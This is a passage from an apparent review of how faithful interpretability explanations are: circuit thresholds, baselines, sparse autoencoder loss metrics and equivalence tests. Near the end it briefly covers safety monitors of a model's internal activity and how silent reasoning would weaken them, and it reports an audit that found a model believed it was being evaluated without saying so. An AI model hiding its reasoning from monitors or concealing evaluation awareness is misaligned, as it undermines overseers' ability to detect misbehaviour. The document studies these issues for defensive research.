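Two of the six give a reason for their threshold, but neither reason explains the specific number. *Circuit Condensation* aims to treat the methods equally, but an allowance of 0.02 or 0.10 would do that too. Elimadi's reason is closer to a definition of "circuit", and it doesn't explain why the threshold is 85% when others use 80%. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a different threshold could have changed their results.

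These numbers are also in some tension with the usual definition of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues both call a circuit faithful if one can ablate everything outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task, yet they accept circuits that change the measured behaviour by 15% or 20%. That may be a sensible approximation, but it needs a justification beyond the definition.

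The strictest range in the table, 99–101%, is a limit on both sides, as in an equivalence test, so a circuit that outscores the full model by 2% fails. Bertolazzi and colleagues could set such a strict range because their circuits needed only 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. They relaxed the standard when arguing that one of their models uses largely the same circuit for two kinds of arithmetic error. The 49 connections common to both circuits kept, on average, 78.6% of the model's performance on one kind and 82.5% on the other. Those figures are reasonable evidence of a common core, but they are far below the study's own range, which suggests that the acceptable loss depended on what the circuit was supposed to show.

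Meeting a threshold on one measure is also weak evidence of how a circuit does on others. In *Circuit Condensation*, 91 of 96 circuits stayed within the accuracy allowance on test data held out until the end. All 24 circuits for an agreement task passed, but their outputs diverged the most from those of the further-trained model they came from (median KL divergence 0.254). All five failures were on a task of continuing a repeated pattern, where the median divergence was only 0.081.

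### The choice of zero

Percentages from different studies look comparable, but they are only comparable if the studies put zero in the same place. The retained share can be rewritten as

$$\text{retained share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{baseline})}$$

where the gap is the full model's score minus the explanation's. The same gap becomes a smaller fraction as the baseline moves down and a larger one as it moves up.

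Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% using a baseline of 0. If the ablated model had still scored 2.0, the same circuit would have retained (3.10 − 2.0)/(3.56 − 2.0), or about 71%.

The baseline can also be negative. Tigges and colleagues and Elimadi both replace the activations outside the circuit with activations from a sentence in which the names have been swapped. A model that receives nothing but swapped activations should prefer the wrong name about as strongly as it used to prefer the right one, for a logit difference of around −3.56. Measured from there, a score of 3.10 is a share of 94%. (This holds the circuit's score fixed to isolate the effect of the baseline. In practice, changing the ablation would change that score too.)

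| Baseline | Share for a circuit scoring 3.10 | Lowest score that reaches 85% | Odds on the right name at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.56 | 94% | 2.49 | 12 to 1 |
| 0 | 87% | 3.03 | 21 to 1 |
| 2.0 | 71% | 3.33 | 28 to 1 |

The full model's odds are 35 to 1. With an 85% threshold, the odds can fall to 12 to 1 under one baseline but only to 28 to 1 under another. The circuit that scores 3.10 passes in the first two rows and fails in the third. The thresholds in use also differ in their baselines. Elimadi subtracts the score of the swapped run, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues divide one logit difference by the other and subtract nothing.

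The choice of baseline matters less when the threshold is very strict. At 99%, the permitted gap is 0.07, 0.04 or 0.02 for the three baselines, and few people would care about the difference. At 80% or 85%, the choice of baseline needs as much justification as the choice of percentage.

### An explanation that did worse than a constant guess

The choice of zero had a large effect in a case from 2022. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had developed *Causal scrubbing*, a way of testing explanations of what each part of a network computes. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head only checks whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Then replacing the head's output with its output on a different string should not worsen the network's performance, as long as the check gives the same result for both strings. For parts that are irrelevant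 under the explanation, the researchers use the output from a random input. They make all the permitted replacements at once and measure how much worse the network performs.

They measured performance by *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over inputs. Lower is better, and a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. To put the result on a scale, they calculated the percentage of loss recovered:

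$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, $L_{\text{model}}$ is the full model's loss, and $L_{\text{random}}$, the baseline, is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. This measures the retained share of performance using loss instead of a score, as is done for sparse autoencoders.

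One of the networks they tested was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, meaning that every bracket has a partner in the right order. It was almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003. According to the explanation, two heads check that the string begins with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. A fairly general version of this account recovered 93% of the loss. The researchers then added claims about how the heads obtain their information, and the score fell. The most detailed version had a loss of 1.22. With a shuffled loss of 4.30, that comes to 1 − 1.22/4.30, or 72%. (A later comment from the researchers gives the figure as 80% in one place, but 72% is the figure in the original results and the one that fits the losses.)

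Recovering 72% sounds like explaining most of the behaviour. But 26% of the strings were balanced, and someone who knew only that could assign every string a 26% chance of being balanced without looking at it. The loss from this constant guess is

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

which is less than half of the explanation's 1.22. On the researchers' own scale, the constant guess recovers 87% of the loss. Of the nine versions of the explanation that they tested, five had a higher loss than the constant guess. If the constant guess were the baseline, the most detailed explanation would have recovered −113%.

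The scale behaves like this because a score of zero is much worse than not knowing the answer. The network is nearly always sure of its answer, so shuffling its outputs produces many confident mistakes. The researchers chose this baseline deliberately because they wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, and a person with no idea why would have to treat its outputs as unrelated to its inputs. They also wrote that the percentage was "not very meaningful as a fraction" and was mainly an aid for comparing explanations, although a figure closer to 100% indicates better agreement with the model.

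The researchers acknowledged that they should have included the comparison with a constant guess originally, but said the result was still meaningful. Causal scrubbing preserves the spread of the network's outputs, so a partly wrong explanation makes its errors with the network's confidence, which greatly increases its loss. The researchers expected that simply rescaling the explanation's outputs would bring its loss well below the constant guess's. The accuracy figures give this prediction some support. The explanation classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. It had evidently captured something about brackets, but was overconfident.

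The reply seems a fair defence of the explanation but a weaker defence of the percentage. Nobody could have told from "72%" whether the explanation was informative but overconfident or simply poor. One of the method's developers later wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. The same developer added that a result like 95% would have made it intuitively appealing to call the explanation basically correct, but no argument is given for that threshold either.

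### Whether the regulators' objection applies to explanations

Agreeing on a baseline would make shares comparable, but it would not show that any of them is high enough. In its 2025 draft, the European Medicines Agency objects to companies that justify a clinical margin as a fraction of the comparator's effect without considering what losing that fraction means for patients. It points out that a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. For example, if a hypothetical treatment saves 20 lives per hundred patients, a new drug that preserves 80% of that benefit saves four fewer lives per hundred. If the older treatment saves one life per hundred, the same 80% means losing one life per five hundred patients.

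GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, while guessing between two names would be right 50% of the time. A circuit that retained 85% of the model's advantage over guessing would be right 91.9% of the time. Its error rate would be 8.1%, more than eleven times the model's 0.7%. Such a circuit might describe the model's main way of reaching the answer quite well, but it would be little use to someone who wanted to know when the model goes wrong.

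It is less obvious that the objection carries over to explanations, because no patient is harmed when a circuit's logit difference falls by 0.46. A defender of fixed shares could say that there is no clinical judgment to make. But researchers find circuits to support claims, and a lost share matters if the missing part could overturn the claim.

Veloso and Schütze took circuits found for one gender task and measured how much of the model's performance they kept on others. Circuits for stating a person's gender kept an average of 77.2% on tasks of the same kind and 72.9% on pronoun-choice tasks, and Veloso and Schütze concluded that circuits transfer better within a kind of prediction. The difference is 4.3 points, but the threshold let each circuit leave out up to 20% of the performance on its own task. Stricter circuits might not show the same difference, and we can't tell from circuits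 that only had to meet the 80% threshold. Their main conclusion, that factual and stereotyped gender are entangled in the model, depends less on the threshold. A circuit found for a stereotyped task kept all of the model's performance on one of the factual tasks, and a stricter threshold seems unlikely to reverse that.

The objection to a fixed threshold therefore applies, because the share of performance a circuit must recover depends on the claim it is used to support. Circuits that recover 80% of the model's performance may be enough to show that two tasks use some of the same components. They are weak evidence that the tasks share almost none, since the shared components could be among those left out. Hanna and colleagues make roughly this second kind of claim when they report little overlap between circuits for different grammatical tasks, so their concession about the threshold is important.

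A fixed share is harder to justify in interpretability than in medicine. In its draft, the European agency accepts a preserved fraction only as a safeguard against a failure of the constancy assumption, and interpretability researchers rarely need that safeguard. The remaining use is to set how much loss is acceptable, which the agency rejects.

A higher share of the model's performance does not always indicate a better explanation, which weakens even the more modest view that shares are useful for comparing explanations when no particular share is proof. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this on circuits from automatic discovery methods. It ran each method 30 times per task, with different random seeds and 100 prompts per run, then compared candidate circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on examples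 the method had not seen, so selecting by score would have rejected the better candidate. Within one group of these misranked pairs, evaluated with zero ablation, the circuit with the better score performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on the new examples. That average covers only misranked pairs, so it doesn't show how common they are.

The remaining option is to require a share so high that the lost performance hardly needs defending. This works well for Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose circuits matched the full model to within 1% using a tiny fraction of its connections. But on indirect object identification, Elimadi's conventionally trained model needed 16 times as many connections to reach 95% as to reach 85%. The larger circuit contained about half of all the connections in the network, so it explains very little. Accepting the smaller circuit means deciding that the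 missing performance is worth giving up, and a percentage doesn't show how much that performance matters.

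## The view that the gap should be judged by what it costs

Some researchers want the gap stated in a unit that lets people judge how serious the loss is, much as European regulators want a clinical margin stated in deaths or points rather than as a fraction of an effect. The simplest unit is the rise in the model's prediction error. A more ambitious one is the amount of training compute that the explanation effectively discards. Researchers can also skip both units and ask whether the explanation fails at its intended purpose.

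### How 91% can describe a much weaker model

The case for this view grew out of work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually test an autoencoder by replacing the activations at a single layer of the full model with its reconstruction of them and measuring the loss on next-word prediction. Papers report the *loss recovered*, normally with zero ablation of the same layer as the baseline.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argued that this percentage leaves people with far too good an impression of autoencoders. One reply gave invented but plausible numbers. Suppose zero ablation produces a loss of 13, the model with the autoencoder in place has a loss of 3, and the original model has a loss of 2. Then

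$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{3 - 2}{13 - 2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

A model with a loss of 2 gives the right next word a probability of about 14% on average, and a model with a loss of 3 gives it about 5% (both are geometric averages). So when the loss rises from 2 to 3, the model loses well over half of the probability it used to put on the right word, but the score is still 91%.

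As with the bracket network, the score is high because the baseline is very poor. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, and a model that ignored its input and gave every entry the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 and recover 20% on this scale. Nobody would call GPT-2 an explanation of GPT-4, but running it in GPT-4's place would probably recover around 90%.

The simplest fix is to drop the baseline and report the rise in loss, here 1.0. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in the same thread that this was his usual practice. It removes the arbitrary choice of baseline, but the reader must still work out whether 1.0 is a lot, which depends on where the model started. As Bushnaq pointed out, going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder to obtain as a model gets better. Bushnaq also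 suspected that a strong model could lose most of its internal structure without its average output changing much. If 5% of GPT-4's circuits can handle most of the common words, destroying the other 95% may raise the loss only modestly.

### From a loss to an amount of compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed measuring the gap in compute. They asked how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch that was only as good as the full model with the autoencoder inserted. The *compute-equivalent loss* is this amount as a fraction of the compute used to train the full model. A figure of 10% means that the model with the autoencoder performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute.

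The conversion relies on a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's loss $L$ from its training compute $C$. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\gamma}$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains however much compute one spends, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and $k$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the curve. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Collect models of several sizes that share a training method, and fit the curve to their losses.
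2. Insert the explanation into the full model and measure the new loss, $L_{\text{expl}}$.
3. Find the compute $C_{\text{expl}}$ at which the curve gives that loss.
4. Divide by the compute $C_{\text{full}}$ that the full model took.

The constant $k$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{C_{\text{expl}}}{C_{\text{full}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{full}} - E}{L_{\text{expl}} - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022), the study behind the Chinchilla model, estimates $E$ at 1.69, and its other figures imply a $\gamma$ of about 0.154 if developers spend their compute in the best way. With these constants, the full model in the forum example is 0.31 above the floor and the spliced model is 1.31 above it. The ratio is 0.237, and raising it to the power 1/0.154, or about 6.5, gives 0.00008. Although the autoencoder recovered 91% of the loss,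 the spliced model performs only as well as a model that developers could train with about 1/12,000 of the compute.

The same law gives very different answers for gaps that look alike on the other two scales.

| Full model's loss | Loss with explanation inserted | Rise in loss | Loss recovered (ablation at 13) | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 91% | 0.008% |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.2% |
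| 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 99% | 16% |
| 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 94% | 34% |

The second and fourth rows have the same rise in loss and almost the same percentage recovered, but the weak model in the fourth row keeps the equivalent of a third of its compute, while the strong model in the second row keeps a five-hundredth.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from a single layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. When they inserted its reconstruction, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On the usual scale, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2%. They put the 98.2% figure in a footnote, explaining that zeroing the layer does so much damage that even a very poor account of the behaviour scores well.

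That was in 2024, but the unit hasn't replaced "loss recovered", which Barez and colleagues still use in their 2026 survey. Bushnaq found most published results hard to convert because papers often left out the original loss or the baseline. The GPT-4 figure was the best Bushnaq knew of, and Bushnaq guessed that most autoencoders would score between 1% and 10%, or lower. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer. A circuit made of autoencoder features needs autoencoders at many layers, so performance would probably drop further.

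Newer work still reports losses that need converting to compute. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a result from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0 and the Chinchilla constants applied, the model would then perform about as well as one trained with a third of the compute. Those are assumptions, and the true figure for Goodfire's model could be quite different, but a reader who sees only "2.9%" can't work out how much compute the rise represents.

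### Objections to compute as the unit

Converting the gap into a compute figure takes substantial resources because it requires smaller models with the same architecture and training data, whereas calculating loss recovered requires only the model and the autoencoder. The standard reply is that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. This is convincing for a company like OpenAI, which had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but less so for an outside researcher who has downloaded a single model with no smaller models in its family.

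Precision is a bigger problem. Nanda agreed with Bushnaq's argument but noted that finding the right scaling curve is usually quite hard. Nobody observes the floor $E$ directly, and in the forum example, lowering it from 1.69 to 1.5 would change the compute-equivalent loss from 1/12,000 to about 1/1,300, a ninefold difference. Both figures imply that the model has become far weaker, so the unit seems good for exposing bad explanations. A rule such as "at least 50%" would be much harder to enforce, since two honest analysts could disagree about whether an autoencoder met it.

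Critics have also objected that the compute figure isn't comparable between sites in the network. An autoencoder hardly affects the loss when it replaces the output of one attention layer, but it affects the loss more on an MLP and most on the running total that all the components add to. A poor autoencoder at an unimportant site could therefore score better than a good one at an important site. Defenders answer that every measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different sites carry different information, and that one could rescale the compute figure for each site. Rescaling would work, but it means measuring each autoencoder against the damage from ablating its site, which brings back the dependence on the baseline that expressing the gap in compute was supposed to remove.

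Even after rescaling, a result of 10% of the compute does not mean that the autoencoder captures 10% of the mechanism. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is worse because it learned less, whereas a model with an autoencoder spliced in may retain everything the original learned but pass distorted activations to its later layers. Bushnaq advised spending time talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse. A more systematic approach is to run the spliced model on standard language benchmarks, as Anders and Bloom did in 2024.

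A good score on any of these measures is also not enough. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature at a time could reconstruct activations perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". In the forum thread, Leo Gao proposed measuring both reconstruction and whether researchers can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active. Progress would then mean improving one without worsening the other.

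### Errors that do more damage than their size suggests

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions. In 2024 Wes Gurnee took activations from GPT-2 small and replaced each one with either its autoencoder reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than the random points did at every layer, with a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as large.

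*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) started from this finding, examined the errors themselves, and found that they are systematic. A linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, or length. Larger autoencoders also mostly reconstruct poorly the same passages of text as smaller ones, so training a larger autoencoder doesn't simply reduce the error evenly across all text.

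It is less certain that the errors are *unusually* harmful. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a random point mostly differs from the original in directions that the network may use little. Moving to a random point may therefore do little damage, which would make the autoencoder's errors look worse by comparison. When Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used an improved baseline for the random directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, the errors no longer looked abnormally damaging. Gurnee's measurement is still valid, but it probably doesn't justify the alarming interpretation.

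### What whole-model replacements leave out

The performance loss is greater when researchers replace many parts of a network at once. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement for an 18-layer model, and the two agreed on half of the test prompts. They reported an average reconstruction error of 11.5% for that model's MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7%, even though they used three times as many features.

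Ameisen and colleagues add errors back to match the full model on a single prompt, and these errors appear in their graphs of the computation as *error nodes*. An error node represents what the features failed to capture at one place in the computation. It influences later parts of the graph, but the graph doesn't show what produced it. It is therefore useful to measure how much of the explanation runs through error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues do with two scores. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step whose inputs are mostly features. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output, and excludes influence that starts at an error node.

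On one sample prompt, their main method scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while an alternative with a separate dictionary for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two methods are about equally good for checking whether most individual steps have an explanation, but the main method is much better for following a chain of reasoning from beginning to end. Requiring a minimum completeness score would therefore not ensure a replacement score high enough for someone who needs to follow the whole chain.

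Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers its completeness further. For another prompt, the default setting cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55, which reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Error nodes can also hide what a researcher most wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. In other cases the missing piece was attention, which their method holds fixed. When the model was asked to complete a sentence about "Aunt Sally", the graph showed that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that earlier word.

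A smaller reconstruction error didn't bring the replacement's mechanisms closer to the model's, either. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the full model and the error-corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test.

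In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the same approach to FLUX.1, a model that generates images by removing noise in several steps and processes text and image information in separate streams. They trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, and traced what activates a given feature. Earlier features accounted for 84% of the signal for text-stream features, but only 46% for image-stream features. In the image stream, another 30% came from error terms and 12% from the model's inputs, and the rest was lost to simplifying the graph.

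By any threshold from the previous section, 46% would fail, yet Mazur and colleagues used these graphs to correct some of the model's colour errors. FLUX.1 tends to draw a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for the "red" image feature, they found text features that associate the object with red. Over eight prompts of this kind, the unmodified model produced the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing the red feature alone raised this to 56%, and suppressing it along with three features from the graph raised it to 82%.

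Three features chosen because they tend to be active at the same time as the red one achieved 77%, and the difference from the 82% achieved with the graph's choices was not statistically significant. The graph's choices destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for the co-active features, but they destroyed it in all 30 attempts to produce a blue strawberry. A very incomplete graph was good enough to improve the intervention, but that success is only weak evidence that the graph is right, since a method with no graph did almost as well.

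### How the acceptable gap depends on the purpose

In his 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Nanda also guessed that autoencoders could be useful even if they lost a great deal of effective compute, and said researchers should think more about how well they serve practical tasks. That later became his team's policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems.

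A pragmatist does not reject an explanation just because the gap is large. Suppose that substituting an autoencoder's reconstructions reduces a model's performance to that of one trained with a hundredth of the compute. The pragmatist would still accept the autoencoder if it helped an auditor find a hidden goal that other methods miss. Even an almost perfect reconstruction would add nothing to that audit if a simpler tool worked just as well.

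Gao defends the ambitious alternative. He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the circuit alone produces the behaviour and the behaviour fails without it. He is making a long-term bet that deep understanding will still hold when models change, while a tool tuned to today's tasks may not. The ambitious view hardly allows a permanent tolerance, because it treats the gap as a measure of how much work remains. A researcher can still publish an explanation with a large gap as progress, without calling it faithful.

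Who is right depends on whether the missing part contains anything that will be needed for the job. Pragmatists can check this now for the tasks they test. They have less evidence about new kinds of prompts, like the scrambled request for malware, where the tool may fail with little warning. Gao's standard would cover such cases if anyone could meet it, but his own team's best autoencoder only reached the 10% figure for GPT-4.

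Anthropic's interpretability team, which built the circuit-tracing method, has since moved a long way towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms but now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring models for misbehaviour and investigating its causes, two tasks that tolerate different errors.

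A monitor watches a model's internal activity for signs of trouble that don't appear in its written reasoning. It can miss many cases and still be worth running, as long as other checks catch most of them. Suppose that reading the model's reasoning catches 90 of every 100 bad actions, and a monitor catches half of the rest. Then 5 get through. If models come to do more of their thinking silently, so that reading catches only 40, the same monitor lets 30 through, six times as many, even though it still catches half of what remains. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which gives some reason to expect a change in this direction. The team already runs such monitors on its products but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

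Investigators start from a known incident and try to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A partial explanation can be very useful to them for suggesting a cause, because they can test it by other means. It would be dangerous as the only evidence, since a plausible but wrong cause leads to the wrong fix.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. One language model describes an activation in ordinary text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. The reconstruction is imperfect, but during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and did not mention it. The researchers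 then checked their case studies with independent methods. Those checks make occasional errors in the descriptions tolerable, which they would not be if the auditors had relied on the text alone.

Another response is to avoid the approximation. Cammarata, in the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had concluded, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a second model to approximate them. If that is right, the reconstruction gap disappears. But pruning the neurons down to a readable number would bring some gap back, as Goodfire's own 2.9% shows, and a person's description of what a neuron does can also be wrong.

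Judging by purpose also requires a reliable way to measure success, and for autoencoders that is in doubt. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for them, by checking how much scores change when a test is rerun on the same autoencoder, how well they track the truth on synthetic cases, and whether they distinguish different stages of training. Two of the tests did badly enough that Chanin recommends abandoning them. One of these is supposed to measure how well an autoencoder helps remove a spurious correlation, which is close to a practical use. Even the most reliable test separated variants of the same design poorly. If a larger gap doesn't lower the score on such a benchmark, a researcher can't yet tell whether the gap is harmless or the benchmark is too noisy to show the harm.

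## The view that the claimant must pass a test against a margin fixed in advance

Researchers have only a limited number of measurements, and if those are noisy enough, almost any gap can look harmless. One response is to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an explanation is faithful. Under this approach, which applies drug regulators' confidence-interval rule to circuits, the researcher must state the largest acceptable gap before the test, and the claim stays unproven until the data rule out anything larger.

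### Why finding no difference proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that the circuit and the full model perform equally well. Failing to reject that assumption may only mean that the data were too noisy to show a difference.

Suppose the margin is 0.10 on some measure of performance and a circuit's true gap is 0.12, so it ought to fail. With few prompts, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.06, and an ordinary test at the 5% level will detect the gap only about 52% of the time. The other 48% of the time, the researcher can report "no significant difference" and suggest that the circuit matches the model. With half as many prompts, the chance of this result rises to 71%. A researcher who wants the circuit to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data.

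### Two one-sided tests

TOST, the standard test for equivalence, reverses the starting assumption. The researcher assumes that the circuit and the model differ by at least the margin, and tries to show that this is wrong. Donald Schuirmann of the FDA described the procedure in 1987 as a way to compare two formulations of a drug, and the psychologist Daniël Lakens wrote a practical primer on it in 2017.

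Write $d$ for the measured gap (the full model's score minus the circuit's), $\Delta$ for the margin and SE for the standard error. The two test statistics are

$$t_1 = \frac{\Delta - d}{\text{SE}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_2 = \frac{\Delta + d}{\text{SE}}$$

A large $t_1$ is evidence against the claim that the circuit is worse by $\Delta$ or more, and a large $t_2$ against the claim that it is better by $\Delta$ or more. The circuit counts as equivalent only if both exceed 1.645, the large-sample cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The two claims can't both be true, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, even though the researcher runs two tests.

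There is a simpler way to apply the same rule, which is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. (The non-inferiority trials described earlier use a stricter 95% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.)

Two invented studies with a margin of 0.10 show how much TOST can differ from an ordinary test. Both measure a gap of 0.04, but the second has fewer prompts.

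| | Precise study | Noisy study |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary test | Difference found (p = 0.046) | No difference found (p = 0.5) |
| 90% interval | 0.007 to 0.073 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| TOST | Equivalent (p = 0.001) | Equivalence not shown (p = 0.16) |

The ordinary test favours the wrong study. In the precise study, the circuit is almost certainly a little worse than the model, but almost certainly by less than 0.10, which is what the claimant needs to show. The noisy study is compatible with no gap and with a gap of 0.13. If its measured gap stayed at 0.04, it would need about 2.7 times as many prompts to pass the test against the margin.

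TOST would pass the bad circuit from the earlier example, which has a true gap of 0.12, only about 0.2% of the time. But at that level of noise it would pass even a perfect circuit only about 2% of the time, so a researcher with a good circuit has to collect more data to pass. This is easier for most researchers than for a drug company, because they can generate prompts from a template instead of recruiting patients.

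For the same reason, TOST adds very little when the sample is large. Wang and colleagues averaged over 100,000 examples, which makes the standard error so small that the test amounts to checking whether 0.46 is smaller than the margin. TOST matters much more when researchers write prompts by hand and have only a few dozen. With 24 prompts, the standard error is about 65 times larger than with 100,000.

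Fixing the margin before seeing the result, for example by registering it publicly, at least makes it possible for the circuit to fail. A margin chosen afterward can always be wide enough for the circuit to pass. In the noisy study, a margin of 0.15 would have turned the failure into a pass. A reasonable objection is that a confidence interval is equally valid whatever the margin, so researchers could publish the interval and let readers apply their own margins. Researchers should publish the interval in any case, but if they haven't fixed a margin in advance, they need another justification for calling the explanation "faithful".

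### Six circuits tested from the opposite starting point

Shi and colleagues applied formal hypothesis tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic: a compiler called Tracr turned short programs into small transformers, so the correct circuit was known from the start. One of the programs reverses a sequence, and the other works out what proportion of the symbols so far are an "x". Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

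- The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a repeated pattern. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it should produce "ley".
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The remaining two, in GPT-2 small, are Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification and a circuit for the greater-than task.

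Three of the tests were deliberately strict. The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random example. The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically related to the full model's. They shouldn't be if the circuit contains everything relevant. The *minimality* test removes the circuit's connections one at a time and compares each effect with that of removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit. Such a path presumably does nothing useful, so a circuit is not minimal if any of its connections matters no more than these random ones.

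| Circuit | How often it outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Scores identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues count the circuit as minimal in their main results but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections mattered significantly more than the random ones. The failures on minimality were substantial, since the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object identification circuit, with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model.

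Their equivalence test has almost nothing in common with TOST apart from the name. Its starting assumption is

$$H_0:\ \left|\,P(\text{circuit outscores model}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1$$

The test's null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of examples, and the circuit passes unless the test rejects this hypothesis. This puts the burden of proof on the critic and makes it easier for a circuit to pass when the sample is small. For example, if a circuit outscores the model on 20% of prompts, the test easily rejects the null hypothesis with 100 prompts, but with 10 prompts the p-value is 0.18 and the circuit passes. With only five prompts, a circuit could lose on every one and still pass (p = 0.09).

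This does not undermine the main finding, because all four circuits from trained models failed even though the test favoured them, but it does make a pass weaker evidence. The independence test also starts from the assumption that favours the circuit, and the induction circuit passed it with a p-value of 0.67 on data from 40 text sequences. That could mean that nothing relevant remained outside the circuit, or that 40 sequences were too few to detect what did. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

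The second problem is that the equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. If a circuit scored exactly 0.01 less than the model on every prompt, it would never win, and would fail badly despite a trivial gap. A circuit that scored 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would have a perfect win rate of 50%. The tolerance of 0.1 thus applies to the win rate, when it should apply to the size of the gap. The induction circuit, for example, had the lowest win rate of the four, yet Shi and colleagues judged it the closest to an ideal circuit on their tests as a whole. Even a perfect explanation fails under the formula. The synthetic circuits always tie with their models and so never outscore them, which is why Shi and colleagues had to set the test aside and pass them by design.

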